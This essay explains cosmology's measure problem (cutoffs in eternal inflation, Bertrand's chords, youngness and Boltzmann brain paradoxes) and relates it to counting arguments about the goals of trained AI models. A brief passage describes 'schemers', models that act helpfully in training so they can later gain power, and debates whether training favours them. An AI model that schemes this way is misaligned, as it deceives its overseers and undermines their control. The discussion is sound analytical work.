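# What cosmology's measure problem teaches about the probable goals of trained AI models

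## Why is it hard to say which of infinitely many things is more common?

The measure problem is an open problem in cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole. Some theories of the early universe imply that ours is one of infinitely many universes, of many kinds. These theories make few predictions unless cosmologists can say which kinds are common and which are rare. But every kind occurs infinitely often, and cosmologists have no agreed rule for comparing one infinite number with another.

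Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar question. Developers train an AI model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks. A great many settings of those numbers would do well, and the resulting models might have the goals that the developers intended or quite different ones. Some well-known arguments about the danger of AI depend on which kind of goal is more common among the models that training could produce. The people who make these arguments also lack an agreed way of weighing one set of possibilities against another.

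### Half of the integers, or two thirds

The simplest example is the fraction of positive integers that are even. We can't calculate it by dividing the number of even integers by the number of all positive integers, because both are infinite. But we can go through the integers in their usual order, stop at some point, and calculate the fraction that are even so far. Two of the first five integers are even, as are three of the first six and 500 of the first 1,000. As we stop later and later, the fraction approaches one half.

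We can also list the same integers with two even numbers after each odd one: 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, and so on. Every integer still appears exactly once, because neither the odd numbers nor the even numbers ever run out. But now two of the first three entries are even, as are two hundred of the first three hundred, and the fraction of even numbers approaches two thirds. With nine even numbers after each odd one, it would approach nine tenths.

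The physicist Alan Guth explains the trouble with counting universes in *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007) with an example that reverses this one, with two odd numbers for each even number. The philosopher John Norton, in *Eternal inflation* (2018), found versions of the example across the cosmological literature and traced the earliest to an article Guth published in 2000.

The stopping point in the example is a cutoff, also called a regulator: a boundary or a weighting that makes an infinite count finite. The limit is the value that the fraction approaches as the cutoff moves outward without end. A measure is a rule that gives each set of possibilities a size, so that one can compare the sizes or turn them into probabilities. An ordering with a moving cutoff acts as a measure in this loose sense, since it gives the even numbers a size of 1/2 or 2/3. (Mathematicians ask for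 more. Under either ordering each single integer has size zero while all of them together have size one, and a measure in the strict sense can't do that on a list.)

Most people would still insist that half of all integers are even. Their reason is that integers have a usual order, by size, which universes lack.

### How inflation produces endless universes

Inflation is a brief period of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists think happened very early in the history of the universe. It would explain, among other things, why the radiation left over from the Big Bang has so nearly the same temperature in every direction. In the simplest picture, an unstable state of space called the false vacuum drives the expansion. It decays much as a radioactive substance does, and wherever it decays, inflation stops and ordinary matter appears. But the false vacuum also expands while it decays.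 Guth points out that in any successful model it expands much faster than it decays, so the total volume of inflating space keeps growing even though every part of it can decay.

Guth illustrates this with a strip of false vacuum. In one step, the strip triples in length and about a third of it decays into what its inhabitants would call a universe. The rest forms two inflating regions, each as large as the original strip, and the same thing then happens to both. After one step there are one universe and two inflating regions, after two steps there are three and four, and after ten there are 1,023 and 1,024. Real decay is random and space has three dimensions, but accounting for both does not change the conclusion. Guth uses the term "pocket universes" for the regions where inflation has ended. Matter, stars and observers can form in them, and according to this theory we live in one.

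In other models, the field rolls slowly downhill instead of sitting in a false vacuum, and it takes small random quantum jumps along the way. In one characteristic interval of time, a region grows into about twenty regions of its original size. If the field jumps upward in more than one in twenty of them, the volume of strongly inflating space increases, so here too inflation never stops everywhere. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. Guth thinks nearly all inflationary models lead to it, though he calls the argument for the rolling-field models less rigorous.

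Pocket universes can differ from each other. String theory, an untested candidate for a unified theory of physics, may allow something like 10^1000 long-lived states of empty space, each with its own apparent laws. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains that quantum effects let new regions form with new values of the so-called constants of nature, and that endless expansion gives even the least likely values time to turn up. An event with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening in any given pocket universe would happen about a trillion times in a trillion trillion of them, and the number of pocket universes has no limit. In Guth's words, "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen infinitely often. An event a million times more likely also happens infinitely often, so the ratio of the two counts is infinity divided by infinity.

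One way to compare infinitely many pocket universes is to count those formed before some date, then move the date later and later. The resulting fractions depend on what "at the same time" means across the whole multiverse. No pocket universe forms within reach of a signal from another, so under relativity some observers would see universe A form before universe B while others would see the reverse, and neither group would be wrong. Cosmologists therefore have to choose a definition, and Yasunori Nomura notes in *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012) that a carefully devised choice can give any ratio one wants.

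Such disagreements can be enormous. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) recounts a dispute over a related question, how likely inflation was to happen. Advocates of inflation proposed a measure that put the probability at almost exactly 1, while Gibbons and Turok, who were sceptical, proposed one that put it at 1 in 10^85.

Physicists have published solutions. Nomura offers one based on quantum mechanics, and *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) offers another, in which the choice of measure becomes a choice of prior probabilities. None has won general agreement. Janssen still calls the problem unsolved, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it among the open difficulties of inflation. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that the problem "has not been fully solved" but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. That may well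 be right for the models in that paper, where every region ends up in the same kind of vacuum. But the paper acknowledges that the problem is worse where there are several kinds of vacuum.

### What there is to count in a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, which may encode a sentence or a picture, into output numbers, which may encode the next word. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the calculation that training can change. Before training, a program draws a random value for each parameter from the initialization distribution, which is usually a bell curve or a uniform range. The program then runs the network on a small random batch of examples and computes the training error, or loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. It uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, changes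 them all slightly, and repeats the process with new batches many times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and most methods that developers use in practice are refinements of it.

Training involves chance in the starting values and the choice of batches, but nobody gets a working language model by chance alone. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw from its initialization distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained model with a probability of about one in a number with 360 million zeros. SGD routinely reaches models that are this unlikely to be drawn at random. It could also have reached a vast number of other models, and we can't say what most of them are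 like until we decide what to count.

We could count at least three kinds of thing. An input-output function is the complete table of a model's output for each input. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all the weights. A program is a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output. People often switch between these, and the counts can differ a lot depending on which one is used.

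In a tiny neural network, how common a function is depends on whether we count functions or parameter settings. Suppose the network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three parameters, each −1, 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by its own parameter, adds the third parameter, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 2^4 = 16 conceivable functions. If all functions count equally, the one that always outputs 0 has a share of 1/16, or about 6%. But 12 of the 3^3 = 27 parameter settings produce that function, so if all settings count equally, its share is 44%. Three of the 16 functions don't correspond to any setting.

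In real networks, too, many parameter settings give the same function, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet stresses in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Since real parameters vary almost continuously, we have to compare volumes of parameter space instead of counting settings, and that requires a measure. Programs raise the same problem as the integers, because infinitely many programs compute each function. For example, a program that prints 0 still prints 0 after someone adds a useless line. Theorists usually deal with this by giving longer programs less weight.

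Programs matter for the question about goals because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One may answer helpfully because it aims to help, and another because it expects that good behaviour now will let it gain power later for its own goals. The AI safety literature calls the second kind a schemer. It might be impossible to tell the two apart by their answers at any point in training.

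A counting argument, in this literature, is an inference from "there are more possible models of kind X" to "training will probably produce kind X". The version that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attack in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* comes from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and its conclusion is that training will tend to produce schemers, because so many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme. (Norton uses the phrase "counting argument" for the reordering of the integers, which is a different thing.)

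### Bertrand's chords

The tiny network has only 27 settings, so its two counts must disagree for some reason other than infinity. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this problem in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

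One way to draw a random chord is to pick its two endpoints at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner lies at the first endpoint. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second endpoint falls on the arc opposite that corner, which happens with probability 1/3.

Another way to choose a chord is to pick a radius, pick a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point falls on the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

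We can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if the midpoint falls inside a circle with the same center and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something different, either the circumference, the radius or the area. All three are finite, so although there are infinitely many chords, no method has to divide infinity by infinity or use a cutoff.

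All three rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. It works for dice and lottery tickets, where everyone agrees on what the possibilities are. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel reviewed attempts to rescue the principle and concluded that Bertrand's paradox still refutes it in its general form. Belrose and Pope mention a cruder case, in which everything has a 50% chance because it either happens or doesn't.

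*Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (Andrei Linde and Mahdiyar Noorbala, 2010) applied the usual cutoffs to a toy model that could be shifted from eternal to non-eternal inflation by varying one parameter. It found that the measure problem may appear even if inflation ends and the universe is finite. Norton traces the problem to indifference. He sees nothing wrong with being equally unsure which of the multiverse's many civilizations is ours, but he thinks it is a mistake to turn that equal uncertainty into equal probability.

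No published work seems to compare the measure problem directly with claims about the goals of trained models. *The Universe Learning Itself*, by Pradeep Singh, Mudasani Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), is close in subject, with a single account that runs from the Big Bang to machine learning. It describes the measure problem but sets it aside as unnecessary to that account. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI with those of creationists, who count possible proteins and conclude that evolution could never have found the ones that work. The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers (2023) observes that even recent cosmological work on uniform probabilities over infinite sets has little connection to the earlier literature on the foundations of probability. Norton's complaint about pocket universes and Belrose and Pope's complaint about neural networks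 are both about the principle of indifference, but applying a lesson from one field to the other is an inference, and it could fail wherever a training run differs from a multiverse.

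## How do cosmologists make an infinite multiverse countable?

Cosmologists treat the multiverse much like the list of integers: they apply a cutoff and take a limit. They start with a finite patch of inflating space, pick out a finite region of its future, and count the events of types A and B there, which could be two different results of measuring the same constant of nature. The limit of the ratio as the region grows is the relative probability of A and B. Bousso (2012), in *New Scale Factor Measure*, writes this as

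P_A / P_B = limit of N_A(η) / N_B(η) as η → ∞

where η sets the size of the region and N_A(η) is the number of A events inside it.

The recipe doesn't specify which finite region to use, and most of the disagreement is about that choice. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel, 2011) reviews the proposals for choosing a region and calls them geometric cutoffs, because they keep or discard an event based on its location in space and time. The recipe also assumes typicality, meaning that what we observe is like a random draw from a stated class, in this case all the observers whose data match ours.

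Many cutoffs require a date for every event. Cosmologists imagine clocks spread through the starting patch, all set to zero and then left to drift freely as space expands. A clock's path through space and time is its worldline, and an event's date is the reading on the clock that passes through it. The clocks can be built in more than one sensible way, and a simple model shows how much the choice matters.

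### Two kinds of pocket universe

Suppose the inflating volume starts at V and lengths grow as exp(Ht), where H is the expansion rate. The volume then grows as V exp(3Ht), if we ignore the slight slowing from decay. Pocket universes of type A form at a rate G_A per unit of volume and time, and those of type B at a rate G_B. Each A pocket gets one observer after a delay d_A, and each B pocket after a delay d_B.

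Now we stop the count when ordinary clocks read T. An A pocket contributes an observer only if it formed before T − d_A, so we add up the pockets that formed until then:

N_A(T) = (G_A V / 3H) × [exp(3H(T − d_A)) − 1]

The formula for B is the same with G_B and d_B. When T is large, the −1 no longer matters, and dividing one count by the other gives

N_A / N_B → (G_A / G_B) × exp(3H(d_B − d_A))

Both V and T have dropped out. If the two kinds of pocket form equally often, but B observers take ten units of 1/H longer to appear, the exponent is 30 and A observers outnumber B observers by about 10^13 to 1. Ten units can be a very short time, since 1/H is microscopic during inflation.

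The delay matters just as much however late the cutoff is, because the inflating volume grows exponentially. If the volume stayed constant, the ratio would be G_A/G_B times (T − d_A)/(T − d_B), and the delay would matter less and less as the last factor approached 1. With exponential growth, about 95% of all the pockets that have ever formed did so within the last 1/H before the cutoff. B observers exist only in pockets at least ten units older than the youngest pockets with A observers, and those older pockets formed when there was 10^13 times less space to form in. Moving the cutoff later therefore adds 10^13 times as many A observers as B observers. Freivogel compares this to a population that grows exponentially until doomsday, in which the fraction of all people ever born who are alive on the last day does not shrink as doomsday moves later.

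We can also date events by how much space has expanded. The scale factor is the factor by which lengths have grown along a clock's path, and scale-factor time is its logarithm. One unit of it passes whenever lengths grow by a factor of about 2.7 and volumes by a factor of about 20. The delays are now amounts of expansion. If x_A and x_B are the amounts by which each kind of pocket expands before its observer appears, measured in these units, the same calculation gives

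N_A / N_B → (G_A / G_B) × exp(3(x_B − x_A))

If both kinds of pocket expand equally, the exponent is zero, so equal rates give a ratio of 1 to 1, even if B observers take much longer to appear by an ordinary clock. Only the clock used to decide when to stop counting has changed, not the pockets or their observers.

The model has one observer per pocket. But a pocket that expands more would have room for more galaxies. If we instead count observers in proportion to volume, we multiply the A count by exp(3x_A) and the B count by exp(3x_B). These factors exactly cancel the penalty for expanding more, so the ratio under scale-factor time is 1 to 1 even when A and B expand by different amounts.

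### From proper time to scale-factor time

Proper time, which an ordinary clock measures along its own path, was the obvious first choice. According to Freivogel, Andrei Linde and collaborators introduced it and several other global time variables in 1993, and Alexander Vilenkin proposed using such a variable as a cutoff for calculating probabilities in 1995. Cosmologists have largely abandoned the proper-time cutoff because it gives a badly wrong age for our universe.

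The argument for scale-factor time is that it treats all inflating regions alike. Every region's volume grows by the same factor in one unit of scale-factor time, whatever its H. The proper-time cutoff instead gives more weight to regions with a higher H, because they gain more volume per second than their neighbours.

But scale-factor time doesn't work well as a time wherever space has stopped expanding. Inside a collapsing region, the clocks fall towards each other and the scale factor shrinks, so the "time" runs backwards. Our own galaxy formed by such a collapse. De Simone, Guth, Salem and Vilenkin gave the first careful definition in 2008, with an extra rule for these regions, and Bousso counts four possible rules in just two papers. Bousso instead stops treating the scale factor as a time. He keeps every event where the scale factor is below a chosen value, and he ends each clock's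 path where it meets its nearest neighbours. A theorem in geometry guarantees that the shortened paths still leave no gaps. This method keeps infinitely many separate pieces of the multiverse, because the scale factor in every collapsing region drops below the chosen value again before the region ends. The later pieces are so thin that the total count stays finite.

Proper time and scale-factor time belong to a family of clocks with one adjustable number, β. A clock in this family ticks at a rate of H^(1−β) per second, so β = 1 gives proper time and β = 0 gives scale-factor time. Linde and Noorbala, in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, work out what the whole family implies for a model with two kinds of outcome. A false vacuum expands at a rate H_0 and decays to the left or the right equally often. Both sides then keep inflating at a lower rate H_s, but the right side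 does so for longer, and in the end it has expanded by N more units of scale-factor time than the left. After that the two sides have identical physics. Leaving out a tiny term for the decay of the false vacuum, the ratio of galaxies on the right to galaxies on the left is

exp[(3 − 3(H_0/H_s)^β) × N]

The ratio of galaxies on the two sides is sensitive to β. If H_0 is twice H_s and N is 10, proper time (β = 1) gives one galaxy on the right for every 10^13 on the left, while scale-factor time (β = 0) gives equal numbers. At β = 0.5 the ratio is about 1 to 250,000, and even at β = 0.1 it is about 1 to 9. At β = −1, the right side has more than 3 million galaxies for every one on the left.

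Linde and Noorbala consider every one of these clocks legitimate, but they point out that each leads to some false prediction unless β equals zero with extreme precision. They write that an optimist could take this as a sign that scale-factor time is special, and a pessimist as a sign that the predictions are unstable in a way that makes no physical sense. The pessimist seems to have the better case, unless someone finds a reason for β = 0 that does not depend on the predictions it avoids.

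### Starting the clocks later

Another proposal tries to make the choice of clock irrelevant. Linde's *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation* (2007) introduced what cosmologists now call the stationary measure. The number of events of each kind eventually grows at a steady exponential rate, but some kinds reach this steady growth later than others. The stationary measure compares their numbers at equal times since each kind began to grow steadily, rather than since the beginning of the universe.

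In the model with A and B pockets, this means stopping the A count at T + d_A and the B count at T + d_B. The delays cancel and the ratio is G_A/G_B, whichever clock we use. In Linde and Noorbala's model, the ratio becomes exp(3N), or 10^13 to 1 in favour of the side that inflates longer, because its galaxies fill a larger volume and forming late no longer reduces their count.

Giving each region its own clock is appealing because, if stars begin to form much later in one region than in another, a comparison on a single date mostly measures the delay. But this requires choosing which physical process starts each clock, and Freivogel writes that he could not find a simple, well-defined version of the proposal that makes the proper-time cutoff agree with observation.

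### Following one worldline

The cutoffs described so far count events throughout the patch's future, including events in regions that can never exchange a signal. In *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, Bousso (2006) proposed following a single worldline and counting only what could interact with it. He took the idea from black holes. Physicists who tried to describe the inside and the outside of a black hole together ran into paradoxes, which they resolved by describing only what one observer could measure. The infinities of eternal inflation also come from regions that are out of contact with each other, so they may result from the same mistake. Freivogel finds this analogy persuasive but still calls such considerations hints.

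The region around a worldline has two versions. *The Entropic Landscape* (2010) defines the causal patch as everything that could send a signal to at least one point on the worldline. The causal diamond includes only the part of the patch that a signal could also reach from the point where the worldline leaves inflation and enters hot, ordinary matter.

Bousso's calculation has two steps. First, he works out how likely the worldline is to enter each kind of vacuum, meaning each long-lived state of empty space. Suppose that vacuum A decays only to B, that B decays to Z with 99% probability and back to A with 1%, and that Z never decays. We can add up how often a worldline enters each vacuum across all its possible routes. If it starts in A, then B gets 50% of the entries, Z gets 49.5% and A gets 0.5%. If it starts in B, then Z gets 98% and the other two get 1% each. These shares don't depend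 on how long the worldline spends in a vacuum or on the volume of space that the vacuum fills.

Then he multiplies each of these probabilities by the entropy that the causal diamond produces in that vacuum. Entropy stands in for observers. Nobody knows what life would require under unfamiliar physical laws, but any observer has to use up free energy, which produces entropy. The choice of region and of which entropy to count still matters. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2007) leaves out the entropy of black holes. According to *The Entropic Landscape*, if the causal patch replaces the diamond, most of the entropy production in our universe comes from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

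Some worldlines enter a vacuum with zero energy and can go on forever. Bousso excludes them because their causal diamonds may contain infinitely many observations. The "census taker" cutoff, which Freivogel calls the most famous unpublished proposal, uses only these worldlines. It counts the events from which a signal can reach such a worldline before some proper time, and then moves that time later and later. Freivogel objects that how we are counted would depend on the tension of the wall between our pocket universe and the census taker's.

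Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin's watcher measure also uses an endless worldline. Many worldlines enter a pocket universe that collapses in a big crunch, where they would normally end. Garriga and Vilenkin assume that their watcher passes through the crunch into another vacuum. It therefore visits infinitely many pockets, and we can calculate how often each kind of event happens along its path. The proposal is natural in the sense that an immortal observer would record these frequencies. No one knows whether anything can pass through a big crunch.

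### Does the starting point matter?

Nobody knows what the starting patch was like, but it may not matter. In the model with A and B pockets, the starting volume V cancelled out. With many kinds of vacuum and a cutoff based on time, the mixture of vacua that grows fastest eventually dominates, whatever mixture came first. Freivogel considers this one of the attractions of eternal inflation, because we then need to know only that the beginning let eternal inflation start. But which mixture dominates depends on the cutoff.

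The causal diamond's results depend on the starting point. In the example with A, B and Z, moving the start from A to B reduced B's share from 50% to 1%. Bousso argues that this is not a defect, because we have no grounds to demand in advance that the result be independent of the starting point, and explaining how the universe began is a separate problem. His reply is fair, but the causal diamond gives no predictions until someone solves that problem or assumes an answer.

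The difficulty comes from vacua like Z, where worldlines end. *Predictions in eternal inflation* (Winitzki 2006) reviews the proof that if there are no such vacua, how often a worldline visits each kind of vacuum in the long run does not depend on where it began. This result should apply to the watcher measure, since its worldline can leave a collapsing pocket.

Winitzki distinguishes volume-based measures from worldline-based measures and describes how each counts pocket universes. In his description, a large number of worldlines leave the same starting patch, and some enter pockets. The volume-based method counts each of those pockets once, however many worldlines enter it, while the worldline-based method counts a pocket once for every worldline that enters it.

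Winitzki suspects that volume-based and worldline-based measures are reasonable answers to different questions. If we want to know what a random observer anywhere in the multiverse would see, we should count all observers, and volume is the better guide. But suppose we know which vacuum we live in and want to leave a sealed box for a later civilization, with a note predicting the constants of nature that civilization will measure. Only observers near the box's worldline could ever find it, so we should follow that worldline from its known start. Asking what kind of universe we should expect to find ourselves in is closer to the first question, and Winitzki prefers volume there.

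### Different rules with the same results

Some proposals agree exactly. One of them uses light-cone time, which dates an event by the clocks that a signal from it could ever reach. We trace those clocks back to the starting patch, and the smaller the volume they came from, the later the event. If that volume is ε, the light-cone time is −(1/3) log ε. This is a natural choice for counting pocket universes, because they expand at almost the speed of light and so fill the region that a signal from their first moment could reach. Vilenkin objects that an event's date then depends on what happens after it.

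Light-cone time covers the whole multiverse, while the causal patch covers only the surroundings of one worldline. Bousso reports that they give the same probabilities if the worldline starts in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy. Scale-factor time also matches the "fat geodesic" measure, which counts events within a fixed physical volume around a worldline, but only as long as the clocks keep moving apart. Freivogel concludes that, of the measures he discusses, only two distinct proposals agree with observation, and that each has a global and a local version.

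These equivalences reduce the number of options, and it is striking that such different descriptions lead to the same numbers. They are weaker evidence that the numbers are right, because the agreement partly results from requiring the worldline to start in the vacuum that the global cutoff makes dominant. The two remaining proposals also still disagree with each other.

Freivogel also describes attempts to derive a cutoff from quantum gravity. Researchers hope that a theory without gravity, defined on the multiverse's infinitely distant future boundary, could describe everything inside the multiverse. Ignoring very small details on the boundary would then amount to ignoring very late events inside. This approach can produce light-cone time, but the result depends on how one ignores the small details, and nobody knows the boundary theory well enough to say which way is correct.

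### What happens if inflation ends

Linde and Noorbala looked for a case where we can check the answer. They changed their model so that the field rolls down a steep slope, to the left or the right, instead of sitting in a false vacuum. Inflation then ends everywhere. They also made space finite and had it collapse after a finite time, so the number of galaxies is finite and we can count them. The two sides start with equal volumes and the right side expands by N more units, so it ends up with exp(3N) times as many galaxies.

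With N = 10 and H_0 twice H_s, as before, the ratios of galaxies on the right to galaxies on the left are as follows.

| Measure | Inflation never ends | Inflation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | 1 to 10^13 | 10^13 to 1 |
| Scale-factor time | 1 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 |
| Causal diamond | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 if inflation is long, 10^13 to 1 if it is short |
| Stationary | 10^13 to 1 | 10^13 to 1 |

The entries for proper time and scale-factor time in the last column come from counting every galaxy that ever forms. A cutoff at a single scale-factor time would make no sense here, because the galaxies on the two sides form at very different scale-factor times and the two kinds may never exist at the same moment.

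The causal diamond gives a different answer from the full count even though everything here is finite. After a long period of inflation, an observer can interact with only a small part of the universe. That part is the same size on both sides, and an observer is equally likely to be on either side, so the extra galaxies on the right are not counted. If inflation is short enough for observers to see the whole universe, the causal diamond agrees with the full count.

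A finite universe needs no cutoff, but we still have to decide what to count. The ratio is 10^13 to 1 if every galaxy matters and 1 to 1 if only the reachable ones do. The problem is worse in eternal inflation, where even people who agree to count every galaxy can get any ratio by choosing a suitable clock.

Only the stationary measure gives the same result whether or not inflation ends. Winitzki had already described exp(3N) as the unbiased answer for a similar model, and he cites a proof that no choice of clock produces it. That counts somewhat in favour of the stationary measure. But Linde invented that measure, and he and Noorbala admit that the others were designed for eternal inflation and need not work outside it. A jump in the predictions when inflation becomes eternal is a problem only if we have reason to expect them to change smoothly.

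### How a recent paper handles the problem

*Eternal inflation near inflection points* is an example of what cosmologists can do without an agreed measure. It studies models in which the field that drives inflation crosses a nearly flat stretch of its potential energy curve. Quantum jumps there can produce dense spots that later collapse into black holes. In rare places, a large jump leaves the field stuck on the flat stretch, and inflation continues forever inside what looks like a black hole from outside.

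Inflation then ends in three kinds of region. The first is the ordinary universe outside the black holes, which can look like ours. The other two are inside the black holes, where some regions roll down from the flat stretch and others first jump back up, then roll down the whole slope again. The paper argues that the ordinary universe is improbable, because any large finite piece of it contains endless regions of the other two kinds. Regions that rolled straight down are too lumpy to last long enough for life. Observers should therefore expect to live in a region that jumped back up, and probably in a small one, where matter would be far less evenly spread on large scales than in our sky. If so, what we observe is evidence against these models.

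The paper bases this conclusion on the claim that most approaches to the measure problem agree, not on a detailed calculation of the probabilities. It cites only Winitzki's review, which does not support so general a claim. Winitzki found no consensus on whether to use the volume-based or the worldline-based measure, and he reported that the two assign the same weights to pocket universes only if there are no dead-end vacua. His review also predates the stationary measure and the first careful definition of the scale-factor cutoff. Four years later, Linde and Noorbala wrote that physicists had proposed dozens of measures, most of which gave different predictions.

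Winitzki explains that whether inflation is eternal does not depend on the clock, and the inflection-point paper confirms for its own models that two different definitions lead to the same criterion. The fractions of different kinds of universe, however, do depend on the clock.

In these models, which have a single kind of vacuum, measures that count volume may well all give the paper's ranking. But a measure like Bousso's, which follows one random worldline, should favour a sky like ours if the worldline starts early in inflation. According to the paper, the field rarely gets stuck, and the stuck regions dominate only because they grow so much, so nearly all worldlines would end in the ordinary universe. If the worldline started on the flat stretch instead, it would most likely roll down into one of the lumpy regions. The paper does not make this calculation, but its conclusion seems to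 depend on the same choice that divided the two groups in Winitzki's review.

It concedes that someone could reject volume weighting and keep the models. But they would lose an important argument that inflation is a likely beginning for a universe. Cosmologists argue that even if inflating regions are very rare at first, they soon make up most of the volume of space.

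## How did cosmologists find out that a cutoff was wrong?

Cosmologists abandoned the proper-time cutoff because of its predictions, not its definition. The definition is simple, and the ratios it gives settle down to definite limits that don't depend on the starting patch. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, argue that a measure is a theory like any other, and should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation. They expect fundamental physics to supply the right measure one day. Until then, they propose picking a simple measure, working out what most observers would see if it were right, and refining or dropping it if that conflicts with what we see.

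The test assumes that we are typical of the observers we count, which some physicists dispute. If we are, the test can be very powerful, because the odds given by two measures often differ by exponentially large factors.

### The youngness paradox

Under the proper-time cutoff, the number of pocket universes of every kind eventually grows at a rate set by the fastest-expanding vacuum, because that vacuum keeps producing all the others. In string theory, lengths in the fastest vacuum might grow by a factor of about 2.7 in roughly one Planck time (5 × 10^-44 seconds).

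Our universe is about 13.7 billion years old. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang compare pockets like ours that have reached this age by the cutoff with pockets that have reached only 13 billion years. The younger ones could form up to 0.7 billion years later, when there was far more inflating space to form in. Since 0.7 billion years is about 4 × 10^59 Planck times, and volume grows as the cube of length, the younger pockets are more common by a factor of about exp(10^60). They may contain fewer observers each, but surely not few enough to offset that factor. Delay reduces the number of pockets in the same way in the model with A and B pockets.

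We can infer how long ago our pocket formed by measuring the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, which falls as the universe expands. It is 2.73 K today and was about 2.9 K a billion years ago. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, point out that under the proper-time cutoff, observers who evolved a billion years faster than us and measured 2.9 K would outnumber us by about exp(10^60) to 1. The result hardly depends on how fast the fastest vacuum expands. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, consider a rate well below the Planck rate and quote the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the chance of finding a temperature below 3 K would be 1 in 10^(10^56).

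A head start of one minute multiplies the number of observers by about exp(3 × 10^45). This favors observers that form without evolving. Random motions in the hot gas of a young universe will very occasionally assemble one. By one estimate, a 100-kilogram object would form this way at 300 K at a rate of only about exp(−10^40), but a one-minute head start outweighs that rarity by far. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang call such observers "Boltzmann babies", after Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist who studied random fluctuations. If the proper-time measure were right, nearly all observers would be Boltzmann babies, surrounded by the hot, dense early universe.

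Bousso, Freivogel and Yang also tried to repair the measure by starting the clocks later, along the lines Linde had suggested. They considered several ways of doing this, but 2.7 K remained an extremely atypical temperature under all of them. Linde and Noorbala, however, cite later work suggesting that the stationary measure avoids the problem.

Scale-factor time avoids it more simply. The universe has expanded by only about 6% in the last billion years, so arriving a billion years later multiplies the probability by (2.73/2.9)^3, or about 0.8. Observing 2.73 K is therefore about 80% as likely as observing 2.9 K, and so is not surprising.

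### Boltzmann brains

A cutoff can also fail by giving too much weight to the distant future. The expansion of our universe is accelerating, and in about ten billion years the energy of empty space will dominate it completely. Even then, space will have a temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 K, so particles will still fluctuate, and very rarely the fluctuations will produce complex objects.

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms in this way. It could be a lone brain with false memories of a life on Earth, and it might exist for only a second. The problem is easiest to see in a single universe that lasts forever. The number of ordinary observers in any part of such a universe is finite, because the stars burn out, but the number of Boltzmann brains grows without limit. For any person at any moment, there would be infinitely many brains with exactly her thoughts and memories. She should then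 conclude that she is almost certainly one of them, and that whatever she sees next will make no sense. But what we see keeps making sense, so a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate conflicts with observation. The physicist Don Page concluded that the least unattractive solution was for our vacuum to decay within about 20 billion years.

In a multiverse both kinds of observer are infinitely numerous, and the cutoff decides which is more common. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, worked out the ratio for scale-factor time. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Ordinary observers appear once in each region, soon after its pocket forms. Boltzmann brains appear at a steady rate b for as long as the vacuum lasts, and the vacuum decays at a rate k. The region's volume keeps growing, but the multiverse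 as a whole grows equally fast, so the growth gives no extra weight to late times. What remains is the fraction exp(−kt) of the region that has not yet decayed at time t. Adding up the brains over all times gives

brains / ordinary observers ≈ b × ∫ exp(−kt) dt = b/k

Boltzmann brains therefore stay rare if the vacuum decays faster than it makes them. The formula leaves out the number of ordinary observers in a region because b and k are so small that the number hardly matters. In this calculation, any factor between exp(−10^14) and exp(10^14) counts as roughly one. The conclusion holds even if the probability of life arising in a region as large as our observable universe is only 10^-1000.

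The condition has to hold in every vacuum that can make Boltzmann brains, because the brains from one exception could outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse. The vacuum that decays most slowly fills nearly all the volume, and it has to meet a stricter condition. Observers elsewhere exist because of very rare jumps from that vacuum to higher energies, so it must make brains even more rarely than it makes such jumps. It probably has to make none at all, which is plausible because a vacuum with such low energy may well have physics too simple for complex structures.

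Whether the other vacua decay fast enough depends on what counts as a brain. De Simone and colleagues estimated rates for several kinds:

| What forms | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| A solar system in which observers then evolve | exp(−10^85) |
| A brain built like ours | exp(−10^51) |
| A computer with a brain's capacity, limited like a hot gas | at most exp(−10^21) |
| The most efficient computer that known limits might allow | at most exp(−10^16) |

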